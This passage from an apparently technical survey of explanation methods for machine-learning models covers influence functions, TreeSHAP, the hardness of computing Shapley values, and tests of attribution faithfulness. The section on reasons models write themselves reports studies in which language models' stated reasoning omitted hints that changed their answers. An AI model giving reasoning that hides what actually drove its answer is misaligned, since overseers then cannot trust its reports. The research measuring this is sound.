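To find out how much a training example contributed to a prediction, one could remove it, retrain the network and compare the outputs. That is too slow to repeat for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. Let L be the loss, which measures the network's error on an example. If example z is removed from n training examples, the loss on a test case changes by approximately

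(1/n) · ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The gradients here are with respect to the network's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A positive result means the example helped, because removing it would increase the error.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and predicts θ for every input. Training on the values 1, 2 and 6 sets θ to their mean, 3. Removing the 6 lowers θ to 1.5, a change of −1.5. The method estimates the change as −1 because it extrapolates from a tiny change in the example's importance. With 1,000 training examples, the error would be only 0.1%.

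Koh and Liang checked the estimates on a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights. They retrained it without each of the 100 most influential images in turn, and the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. They also explained why a larger network recognised a photograph of a fish. Some of the most helpful training images were of dogs, which an attribution over the fish's pixels could not have shown.

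#### Larger networks

The approximations are much less accurate for larger networks. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random 1% subsets of the training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and retrained the network each time. Existing methods' predictions of the test losses correlated only weakly with the actual losses, at about 0.25. MAGIC reached 0.96 by computing the influence exactly, working backwards through every training step. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, it reached 0.97 on the fine-tuning data, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

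Achieving this accuracy takes three to five times as much computation for each explained prediction as training the model, and the estimates get worse as more data is removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce this computation by estimating the scores for many predictions together. Methods that need less computation have a mixed record on language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a search formula based on matching words, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

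#### Which part of which training image?

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine training examples with pixel attribution.

1. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, once for the test image and once for a training image.
2. They measure how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. If they align, a training step on the training image would also reduce the error on the test image.
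3. They take the gradient of this similarity with respect to the training image's pixels and smooth it with SmoothGrad.

In one experiment, a network was trained to tell sheep from cows using photographs in which every sheep image had a red square in the corner. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint of the cause. The new method highlighted the red square in the most influential training image. No heatmap of the test image could have highlighted the square, because that image didn't contain it.

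They also tested the maps on CIFAR-10 by keeping only some pixels of a training image and taking one more training step on it. The test loss fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. This result supports the ranking of pixels, but the test measures how training on the image would change the finished network, which may differ from how the image affected the network during training.

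Koh and Liang used the influence of individual features in the training data to explain errors in a model of hospital readmissions. They found that four children in the training data were responsible, and that the column marking them as children accounted for much of their influence. This contradicts Bacha and George's claim that Koh and Liang used pixel-level influence, the same idea applied to images, only to tamper with training data and didn't recognise its value for explanation.

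### Concepts

If a heatmap highlights a bird's head, the network may have responded to the beak, the colour or the texture. Concept-level explanations are meant to separate these possibilities by scoring those of the network's internal features that people can recognise.

Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced concept relevance propagation in 2022. It runs the backward pass of LRP to a hidden layer, keeps the relevance of one unit, sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels. Repeating this for other units gives each one its own heatmap. Suppose a score of 4 consists of 3 from a unit that responds to stripes and 1 from a unit that responds to grass. The stripe unit passes 2 to the left half of the image and 1 to the right, and the grass unit passes its 1 to the right. An ordinary heatmap gives each half 2, but the separate heatmaps show that 1 of the right half's 2 comes from the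 grass unit.

To find out what a unit represents, the researchers look at the images in which it received the most relevance. In a network trained on ImageNet, they traced part of the evidence for the class "safe" to units that responded to watermark lettering. An ordinary heatmap could have highlighted the same area without showing what those units detect.

The main weakness is that a person names a unit's concept by guessing from a handful of images, which is unreliable for units with several unrelated meanings. Switching a unit off, as in the ice bear example, tests whether the unit affects the output but not whether its name is right.

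Another option is to choose the concepts in advance. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a layer of named concepts into a diffusion model. A user switches a concept on or off, and the model edits the relevant parts of the image. On photographs of faces, the method flipped predictions at least as often as earlier methods that rely on a separate classifier for noisy images, and its pictures stayed closer to the originals. But a fixed list can't reveal a pattern that isn't on it, such as a watermark.

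### Reasons the model writes itself

A language model can explain an answer in words, often by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Unlike scores for parts of the prompt, this text can include a rule or an intermediate result. However, the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer.

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to edit that reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. If an answer stays the same despite these edits, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

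In another test, from 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The test also covers only influences that researchers think to add to the prompt. An attribution over the prompt might have revealed the hint's influence when the written reasoning left it out.

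*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) instead tests whether the stated steps are enough to reach the answer. A second model receives only the steps, without the question or intermediate results, and tries to carry them out. Among questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly, the second model reached the correct answer for 98% of school-level maths problems, but for only 39% of questions that required combining facts from several sources. Yang calls an explanation trustworthy if it passes, but passing doesn't show that the first model used the steps. A justification made up after that model had settled on an answer would also pass if it described a valid method.

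The wrong answers are more informative about faithfulness. Working from Gemini 2.0 Flash's written steps on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the second model reached the correct answer for 20% of the questions Gemini got wrong. In some of these cases, the second model may have guessed or corrected a faulty step. In the others, Gemini's answer didn't follow from its stated reasoning.

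## Are other kinds of model easier to explain?

Small linear, additive and tree models are easier to explain than networks, because a person can work out each feature's contribution from the model itself. Nobody can do this by hand for a collection of hundreds of trees, but a program can compute Shapley values for such a collection in a fraction of a second. For neural networks, results in complexity theory suggest that no method can compute them both quickly and exactly in general.

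### Linear and additive models

Suppose a linear model predicts a flat's monthly rent from its area in square metres and its distance from the city centre in kilometres:

rent = 200 + 10 · area − 30 · distance

The average flat has 60 square metres and is 5 km out, so its predicted rent is 650. For a flat with 80 square metres, 4 km out, the prediction is 880. The extra area adds 10 · (80 − 60) = 200 and the shorter distance adds −30 · (4 − 5) = 30, which together account for the difference of 230. In general,

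ai = wi · (xi − average of xi)

Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give these numbers when the baseline is the average flat, so only the choice of baseline is open to dispute.

Correlated features make the weights harder to interpret. Suppose the data also list the number of rooms, and every flat has exactly one room per 20 square metres. The three models below predict the same rent for every flat in the data, but their weights give different explanations for the rent of the 80-square-metre flat.

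| Weights | Contribution of area | Contribution of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per square metre, 0 per room | 200 | 0 |
| 4 per square metre, 120 per room | 80 | 120 |
| 16 per square metre, −120 per room | 320 | −120 |

Each explanation is correct for its own model. Features in real data are rarely perfectly correlated, but a slightly different training sample can still change the weights substantially. With hundreds of correlated features, no single weight means much on its own.

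A linear model can also rely on the wrong features because it can't fit a curved relationship. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, simulated a medical outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, logistic regression gave increasing weight to irrelevant features, even while it was still as accurate as boosted trees. They conclude that trees can be more interpretable than linear models. But this is a reason to distrust what the linear model learned, not the explanation of its predictions, because the weights still described the model correctly.

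A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

f(x) = c + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fd(xd)

The curve for area might rise steeply up to 50 square metres and then level off. A feature's contribution is the height of its curve at the flat's value for that feature, minus the curve's average height. Explainable boosting machines build such models from trees that each use at most two features, as Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) describe in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*. The terms for pairs of features capture some interactions, but the reader has to interpret a surface instead of a curve. Correlated features cause the same problem as before, because one curve can rise while another falls to compensate.

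### Single decision trees

The explanation for a decision tree's prediction is the path the case took through the tree, such as "fever, and cough, so high risk". *Decision trees*, an overview of the field, suggests limiting a tree's depth to keep such rules readable. A tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves. The path to each leaf is at most 20 conditions long, but a reader can't see at a glance which conditions mattered.

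Even a short path through a decision tree can include conditions that made no difference. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, discuss a small tree that classifies positions in tic-tac-toe. For one position, the path tests five features, but two of them guarantee the prediction whatever the other three are. They also cite a proof that some trees have a path testing every feature even though one feature alone determines the prediction. A program can quickly find a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, but they doubt that most people could find one by looking at the tree.

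### Tree ensembles and TreeSHAP

Random forests and boosted models contain hundreds of paths, too many for anyone to read. But they are the main complex models with a fast algorithm for computing Shapley values, so they have become the second most studied models in local explanation, after neural networks.

An earlier method, by Ando Saabas, follows the case down each tree and credits each split's feature with the change in the average output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example where this goes wrong. The first tree splits on fever first, and gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. The second tree splits on cough first, and adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. For a patient with both symptoms, the attributions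 are as follows.

| Tree | Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms needed | Saabas | 20 | 40 |
| Both symptoms needed | Shapley values | 30 | 30 |
| Cough adds 10 | Saabas | 40 | 25 |
| Cough adds 10 | Shapley values | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in the second tree, but its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25, because the Saabas method tends to give too little credit to features near the top of a tree. When 34 people were shown the first tree and asked to divide the credit, the most common answer was an equal split.

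#### How the algorithm works

TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues introduced in that paper, first needs a value v(S) for each set S of known features. This value comes from sending the case down the tree. At a split on a known feature, the case follows the branch that matches its value for that feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches, each weighted by the share of training cases at that split that took it. The weighted average of the predictions at the leaves it reaches is v(S).

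Repeating this for every set would take 2^M passes for M features. TreeSHAP makes a single pass and records what share of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. It has to keep the sizes apart because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. This works because a leaf depends only on the features along its path, and because the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of their separate Shapley values. The running time is proportional to

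T · L · D²

for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. With 1,000 trees of depth 10, that is about 100 million steps, while 100 features have about 10^30 subsets. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction of such a model in 0.08 seconds. Unlike KernelSHAP, the algorithm has no sampling noise.

Another version compares the case with one baseline row at a time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this is fast. Suppose that to reach a leaf with value u, a mixture of the two rows must take a particular a features from the case and b features from the baseline. Only one combination of the features on that path reaches the leaf, so its contribution has a short formula:

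- each of the a features gets u · (a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!
- each of the b features gets −u · a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

In the first fever tree, comparing a patient who has both symptoms with one who has neither gives a = 2 and b = 0, so each symptom gets 80/2 = 40. Averaging over all four kinds of patient as baselines gives each symptom the 30 shown in the table. The running time is proportional to T · L · R, where R is the number of baseline rows.

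Some trees allow further shortcuts. In CatBoost, a popular boosting program, every split on the same level of a tree applies the same test, so a tree of depth 6 uses at most six features. Filom and colleagues use this to compute the values for every leaf in advance, so explaining a case mostly means looking them up.

#### When is TreeSHAP exact?

The version with baseline rows gives exact Shapley values when the features left out of S are replaced with values from those rows, independently of the features in S. The version that uses the tree's training counts is exact only for its own definition of v(S), which can depend on how the tree is arranged.

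For example, suppose that of 100 patients, 60 have both a fever and a cough, 10 have only a fever, 10 have only a cough and 20 have neither. A tree splits on fever first and returns 1 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for the rest. If only the cough is known, the algorithm gives the fever branch a weight of 0.7, because 70 of the 100 patients have a fever. The correct weight is 0.86, because 60 of the 70 patients with a cough also have a fever. If only the fever is known, the algorithm uses the correct weight of 0.86 for the cough branch. So it uses independent replacement for fever and conditional replacement for cough.

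For a patient with both symptoms, fever gets a score of 0.28 and cough gets 0.12. A tree that splits on cough first makes the same predictions but reverses the two scores. Independent and conditional replacement, applied consistently, would each give both symptoms 0.2.

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) uses data with the same proportions to prove that equivalent trees can get different explanations. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the problem to the hidden assumption that a split's feature is independent of the others. Filom and colleagues show that this version estimates neither independent nor conditional Shapley values, even with very large datasets.

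### How hard are exact Shapley values?

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. All known algorithms for the problems called hard below take exponential time in the worst case, and few experts think a fast one exists.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. It is at least as hard because the values add up to f(x) minus the average output, so anyone who could compute them quickly could also get the average quickly. The average is easy to compute for a linear model, where it is the output for the average input, and for a tree, where it is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. The average probability from a logistic regression is hard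 to compute, so Shapley values for that probability are too. The same is true of sigmoid networks, which include logistic regression as a special case. Shapley values for the logit, which is a weighted sum, take one multiplication per feature.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to other ways of replacing missing features. Its main results and those of Van den Broeck and colleagues are as follows.

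| Model and output | Fixed baseline or independent replacement | Conditional replacement with dependent features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Tractable | Hard |
| Single decision tree | Tractable | Hard |
| Summed score of a tree ensemble | Tractable | Hard |
| Majority vote of a tree ensemble | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid network | Hard | Hard |

The last column shows that even simple models can be hard to explain. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a model that just returns one of its inputs. The difficulty comes from the data, because the method must work out what every set of known features implies about the unknown ones. The computation is still hard when the data are a finite table, so they say no repair to TreeSHAP can give exact conditional values in polynomial time.

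Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks even with a single fixed baseline. Marzouk and colleagues proved this by building a network that imitates a vote in which parties have different numbers of votes and a motion needs a certain total to pass. Deciding whether a party can ever change the result is known to be hard. If three parties have 4, 4 and 1 votes and a motion needs 8, the smallest party can never change the result, but with 60 parties there are about 10^18 combinations to consider. A party's exact Shapley value is zero only if the party can never change the result, so computing it would settle the question.

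#### Networks that are tractable

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, found an exception in binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. A neuron in such a network only counts how many inputs match its weights and checks whether the count reaches a threshold R. The researchers convert the network into a chain of small tables, for which independent Shapley values are tractable. The conversion takes time proportional to

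R^W · (a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs)

where W is the width, the number of neurons in the widest layer. With R = 5 and W = 3 the first factor is 125, but with W = 100 it is about 10^70. Depth matters much less. A narrow network with low thresholds is tractable however many layers it has, while a wide one is hard even with a single hidden layer. Most networks in use are far wider than this and have more precise weights, so the result is more useful for designing new networks than for explaining existing ones.

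#### What follows for explanations of networks

Shapley values for networks are therefore usually estimates. The hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't show that the estimates are bad. With ten features and one baseline, 1,024 runs give exact Shapley values for any network. The results also don't apply to every kind of explanation, since a network's gradient can be computed exactly and quickly. But a user who wants Shapley values for a photograph or a long prompt has to accept some error, which a user of boosted trees can often avoid.

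### Should people use interpretable models instead?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should make such decisions with models they can understand directly, instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts this about as accurately. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, so if people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. Because its formula is secret, a judge may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

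Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations can't be fully faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so the linear model could have used race as a stand-in for them.

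This objection works well against surrogate models, but less well against gradients and exact Shapley values, which don't try to imitate the model and can be true statements about it. Rudin's complaint that explanations leave too much out applies to gradients and Shapley values as well. For one photograph of a dog, for example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) objects to TreeSHAP on similar grounds. A user who learns that a mortality score of 4 is 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2 still doesn't know why those numbers are right.

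Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that interpretable models need explaining too. Besides the redundant tree paths, they consider decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules like those in Rudin's alternative to COMPAS. A rule applies only if no earlier rule did, so the reason for a prediction can involve several rules. They prove that deciding whether any change to the input would alter the prediction is hard in general. This is a problem for long lists, but a person can check three rules like Rudin's by hand. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still see a reason to use such models, since programs can explain them rigorously and, in practice, efficiently.

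#### The accuracy of simple models

Much of the dispute is about how much accuracy people lose by choosing a simple model. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images, but says she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. On three medical datasets, however, Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees significantly outperformed both linear models and neural networks.

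The relative performance of trees and networks on tables has changed over time. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree ensembles still beat deep networks on medium-sized tables of about 10,000 rows. In 2023, a larger comparison by Duncan McElfresh and colleagues found that the difference was often negligible. *OmniTabBench* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons used different and rather limited collections of datasets, which may explain some of the disagreement.

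The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are networks, usually transformers, trained in advance on many tables. They take a new table's labelled rows as input and predict the missing labels without further training. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that one of them, TabPFN, outperformed tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Later versions include *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and TabPFN-3. Boosted trees remain a standard comparison, and *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling* (2026) calls them strong practical baselines.

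Trees are no longer clearly the most accurate models on small and medium-sized tables, but they still have the advantage of TreeSHAP. A team that switches to a foundation model loses TreeSHAP and may also have more to explain, because each prediction depends on the labelled rows as well as on the case itself.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Developers can build some of the explanation into a language model, though nobody has a set of three rules that could replace one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. During training, the model learned to predict these concepts as well as the text.

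A concept layer sits between the transformer and the output. It writes the final vector as a sum of parts for known concepts, a part for information that the library doesn't cover, and a remainder. Since a logit is a weighted sum of that vector's entries, it splits exactly into the same parts:

logit = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

A user of Steerling-8B can strengthen or suppress a concept by editing the part that corresponds to it. The model also reduces the problem of unrealistic masked inputs because it is a diffusion language model. Such models are trained to fill in hidden tokens, so a prompt with some tokens masked resembles their training inputs.

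Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. In smaller models, adding the concept layer slightly reduced performance, and the reduction didn't grow as they increased the training computation about a thousandfold. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. This is good evidence that interpretability need not reduce performance more and more as models grow, though the models were small by current standards and the developer did the testing.

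The exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to logits. An ordinary deep transformer computes how strongly each concept is present, so explaining why the model detected a concept in a given prompt still requires attribution methods.

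## How can one test whether an explanation is true to the network?

Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a real network, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. Every test they use can pass an unfaithful explanation or fail a faithful one.

If a heatmap for a photograph of a dog highlights the carpet, the explanation method may be wrong, or the network may really rely on the carpet. Nauta and colleagues point out that one can't distinguish these cases by visual inspection. Similarly, a heatmap that covers the dog may look right even if the network used something else.

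Many papers still judge explanations only by visual inspection. Of the 312 method papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 33% offered only hand-picked examples, 58% measured the quality of the explanations and 22% tested them on people. The share that measured quality rose slightly over the years. But most of these papers measured only one or two properties. In the 73 that measured exactly one, it was often how well the explanation fitted existing knowledge, which tests whether the explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the network.

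People who apply the methods check the explanations even less. Saarela and Podgorelec found that over 58% of the 512 application papers they reviewed didn't evaluate the explanations at all. About 20% relied on examples, 19% used some quantitative measure and 8% asked domain experts.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes features in the order the explanation ranks them, from most to least important, and records the network's score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Researchers usually report the area under each score curve, which is the average score over the test.

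Suppose an image has five patches, A to E, which contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 to a score of 1. One explanation ranks them correctly, and another ranks them C, E, A, D, B.

| Patches removed or restored | Deletion, correct order | Deletion, other order | Insertion, correct order | Insertion, other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
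| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

A random order would average 0.40 on deletion and 0.60 on insertion, so the second explanation does worse than chance on both. Both tests depend only on the order of the scores, so an explanation that gave the patches scores of 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would get the same perfect result as the true contributions.

In this example the contributions add up, so the two tests always agree, but they can disagree in a network. Suppose instead that A or B alone is enough for a score of 1 and the other patches do nothing. The order A, C, D, E, B then gets a perfect insertion average of 1, but its deletion average is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for an order that starts with A and B.

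On real networks, a method can score well on one of the two tests and badly on the other. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on a sample of ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Guided Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score (0.038) but scored only 0.279 on insertion.

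The shape of the maps probably explains much of this. Grad-CAM highlights a large connected region, so insertion soon restores a recognisable object. But removing scattered pixels can spoil the whole image after a few steps. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also finds that insertion tends to favour broad maps and advises against ranking methods by insertion alone.

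#### The choice of replacement

These tests replace the removed patches of an image with something else, and the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, using replacements that included zeros, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and filtered versions of the image. In the deletion test, the ranking of the methods changed greatly from one replacement to another.

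The order looked much more stable under insertion, but for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured each altered image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. Insertion starts from such an image, so it favors whichever method brings the image close to the training data in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score comes early, while the image still looks fairly normal.

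The problem arises even in a linear model. Picard and colleagues prove that if removed features are set to zero, ranking features by weight times value gives the lowest deletion curve. Gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all produce this ranking. In the earlier investment example, this ranking puts x1 first, since setting x1 to zero costs $105,000 and setting x2 to zero costs $10,000. But if removed features instead take the values of a typical investor with $100,000 in x1 and nothing in x2, replacing x1 changes nothing and x2 comes first.

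They also claim that the plain gradient gives the best ranking when the test adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. Their proof has a sign error. Adding a positive number raises the output most where the weight is largest, so the gradient's ranking gives the highest deletion curve, whereas the best ranking gives the lowest. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking depends on what replaces the removed features.

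A poor replacement can also hide the differences between methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested explanations of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and also tried attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's attention computation instead of replacing its pixels. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better.

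| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random ranking, probably because the black value lay outside the range of real scans and the network's confidence collapsed whichever patches were blacked out. With attention masking, the same maps scored much better than random. The test used only 116 scans and a network with 57% accuracy, so the methods may rank differently on other networks.

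#### Attempts to fix the replacement

One response, used by Schinagl and colleagues, is to average the scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. This makes the result less dependent on any one choice, but a reader can no longer see whether the scores differed between replacements.

Researchers also commonly subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number. Picard and colleagues found that the resulting ranking still changed depending on what replaced the removed inputs.

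When a network reads a sequence of tokens, the analyst can leave tokens out instead of replacing them, which is cleaner. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining video models, is tested both by filling the removed regions with the average of the clip and by feeding the model only the remaining tokens. But a shorter sequence may also be an unusual input for the model.

Filling the removed region with a generative model can restore the evidence that was removed, as with the dog's face earlier. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If that snow were removed, the generative model would fill the region with more snow.

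One proposal is to search for an image that is empty for the network, meaning that the network's last layer receives only zeros. On the measures used to test the proposal, this image removes more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. However, the search must be repeated for each network and may not find the best image.

#### Which class the test follows

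A deletion curve usually follows the score of one class, which favors maps made for that class. In Poolpol and colleagues' tests with attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 (lower is better), while attention rollout, which returns the same map for every class, scored 0.413. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its score worsened to 0.475. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore seems to come from class information.

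The usual tests also don't cover comparisons between classes. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" If a dog's face is good evidence for both breeds, deleting it lowers the husky score, so a map that highlights the face passes the deletion test without showing what separates the two. They propose new measures for questions of the second kind.

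#### Testing the numbers as well as the order

Some tests check the size of the attributions. The simplest checks completeness, but Sarpong and Commey note that methods that satisfy it by design pass automatically.

Infidelity, another measure that Kowsar and colleagues used, adds small random changes to the input. For a list of changes e, it compares the predicted effect with the actual one:

infidelity = average of [e1a1 + e2a2 + ... − (f(x) − f(x − e))]²

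In the small network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), lowering both inputs by 0.3 from (2, 1) leaves the output at 1. The gradient correctly predicts no change. The Integrated Gradients scores of 2/3 and 1/3 predict a change of 0.3, for a squared error of 0.09, but they are meant to divide the output among the inputs, not to predict the effect of small changes. With small noise, infidelity favours methods that measure sensitivity over methods that divide up the output.

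Kowsar and colleagues also rescaled every map to the range 0 to 1 before applying the measure. The predicted effects were then no longer in the output's units, so their infidelity results are weak evidence about the original attributions.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which uses retraining to address the problem of unfamiliar images. For each explanation method, they remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Altered images are familiar to the new network, so a drop in accuracy should mean that useful information was removed. Several popular methods did about as well as a random ranking.

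However, ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful explanation ranks that column first, but a network retrained without that column can learn the same rule from the other one and lose no accuracy. Under ROAR, this would count as a failure of the explanation. For images, ROAR tests whether the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image lacks, so the result depends on the data as much as on the network.

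The removed area can also reveal the class. If a method outlines a bird and the test paints the bird grey, a new network can learn to recognise birds from the shape of the grey patch. A later test called ROAD makes this harder by filling each removed pixel with a noisy estimate from its neighbours. ROAD also doesn't need retraining, whereas ROAR needs a new network for each combination of method and amount removed, so testing 10 methods at 5 levels takes 50 training runs even without repeats.

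### Randomising the network

If an explanation depends on what the network learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

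Guided backpropagation is the best-known failure. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that contains no information about the classes. A viewer could easily mistake the highlighted edges for the features the network used.

In the results of Kowsar and colleagues for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, guided backpropagation had the best average rank over six measures, none of which checks whether the map depends on the trained weights. A method can therefore do well on a broad set of tests and still miss most of what the network learned.

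Passing a test of sensitivity to the network's weights is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a program that returned new random numbers every time would pass perfectly. Nauta and colleagues therefore describe this sensitivity as necessary but not sufficient. They also recommend several random draws of the weights, in case two maps look alike by chance.

Alexander Binder and colleagues criticised the test in 2023 for a related reason. Noisy, uninformative maps tend to score well because they change completely. A faithful map may keep part of its shape, because randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, and units that were strongly active before are still likely to have a large effect on the output. The amount of change is therefore a poor way to rank methods, although a map that doesn't change at all is still a serious warning.

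Researchers still use the test as a basic check. *READ* randomises all the weights of its video model at once, which avoids the problem of intact early layers.

### Data with known answers

Researchers can also generate data from a known rule, train a network on it and check whether the explanations recover the rule. Shrikumar and colleagues did this in their DNA experiment, where they planted the patterns themselves. This method comes closest to checking explanations against a known correct answer, provided that the network learned the intended rule.

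High accuracy supports the assumption that a network uses the intended features, but doesn't prove it. If two features are always equal in the data, a network can use either one and be right every time. An explanation that names the unintended feature may then be correct about the network. A better check is to change the two features separately and see which one affects the output.

Another version applies the explanation method to a model that people can read, such as a linear one. This can catch programming errors, but it's an easy test because most of the main methods agree on a linear model when they use the same baseline.

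Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on artificial data with known explanations, and found that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. Explanations also got worse as the number of features grew, especially LIME's. These results come from a short conference abstract, but they fit the earlier finding that correlated features make it unclear what it means for a feature to be "absent".

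For images, researchers have built artificial scenes. With FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds, they can remove a beak or a wing and redraw the bird without it. This leaves no grey square in the picture, and a training set can include birds with missing parts. However, networks may treat cartoon birds on simple backgrounds differently from photographs.

### Overlap with the object

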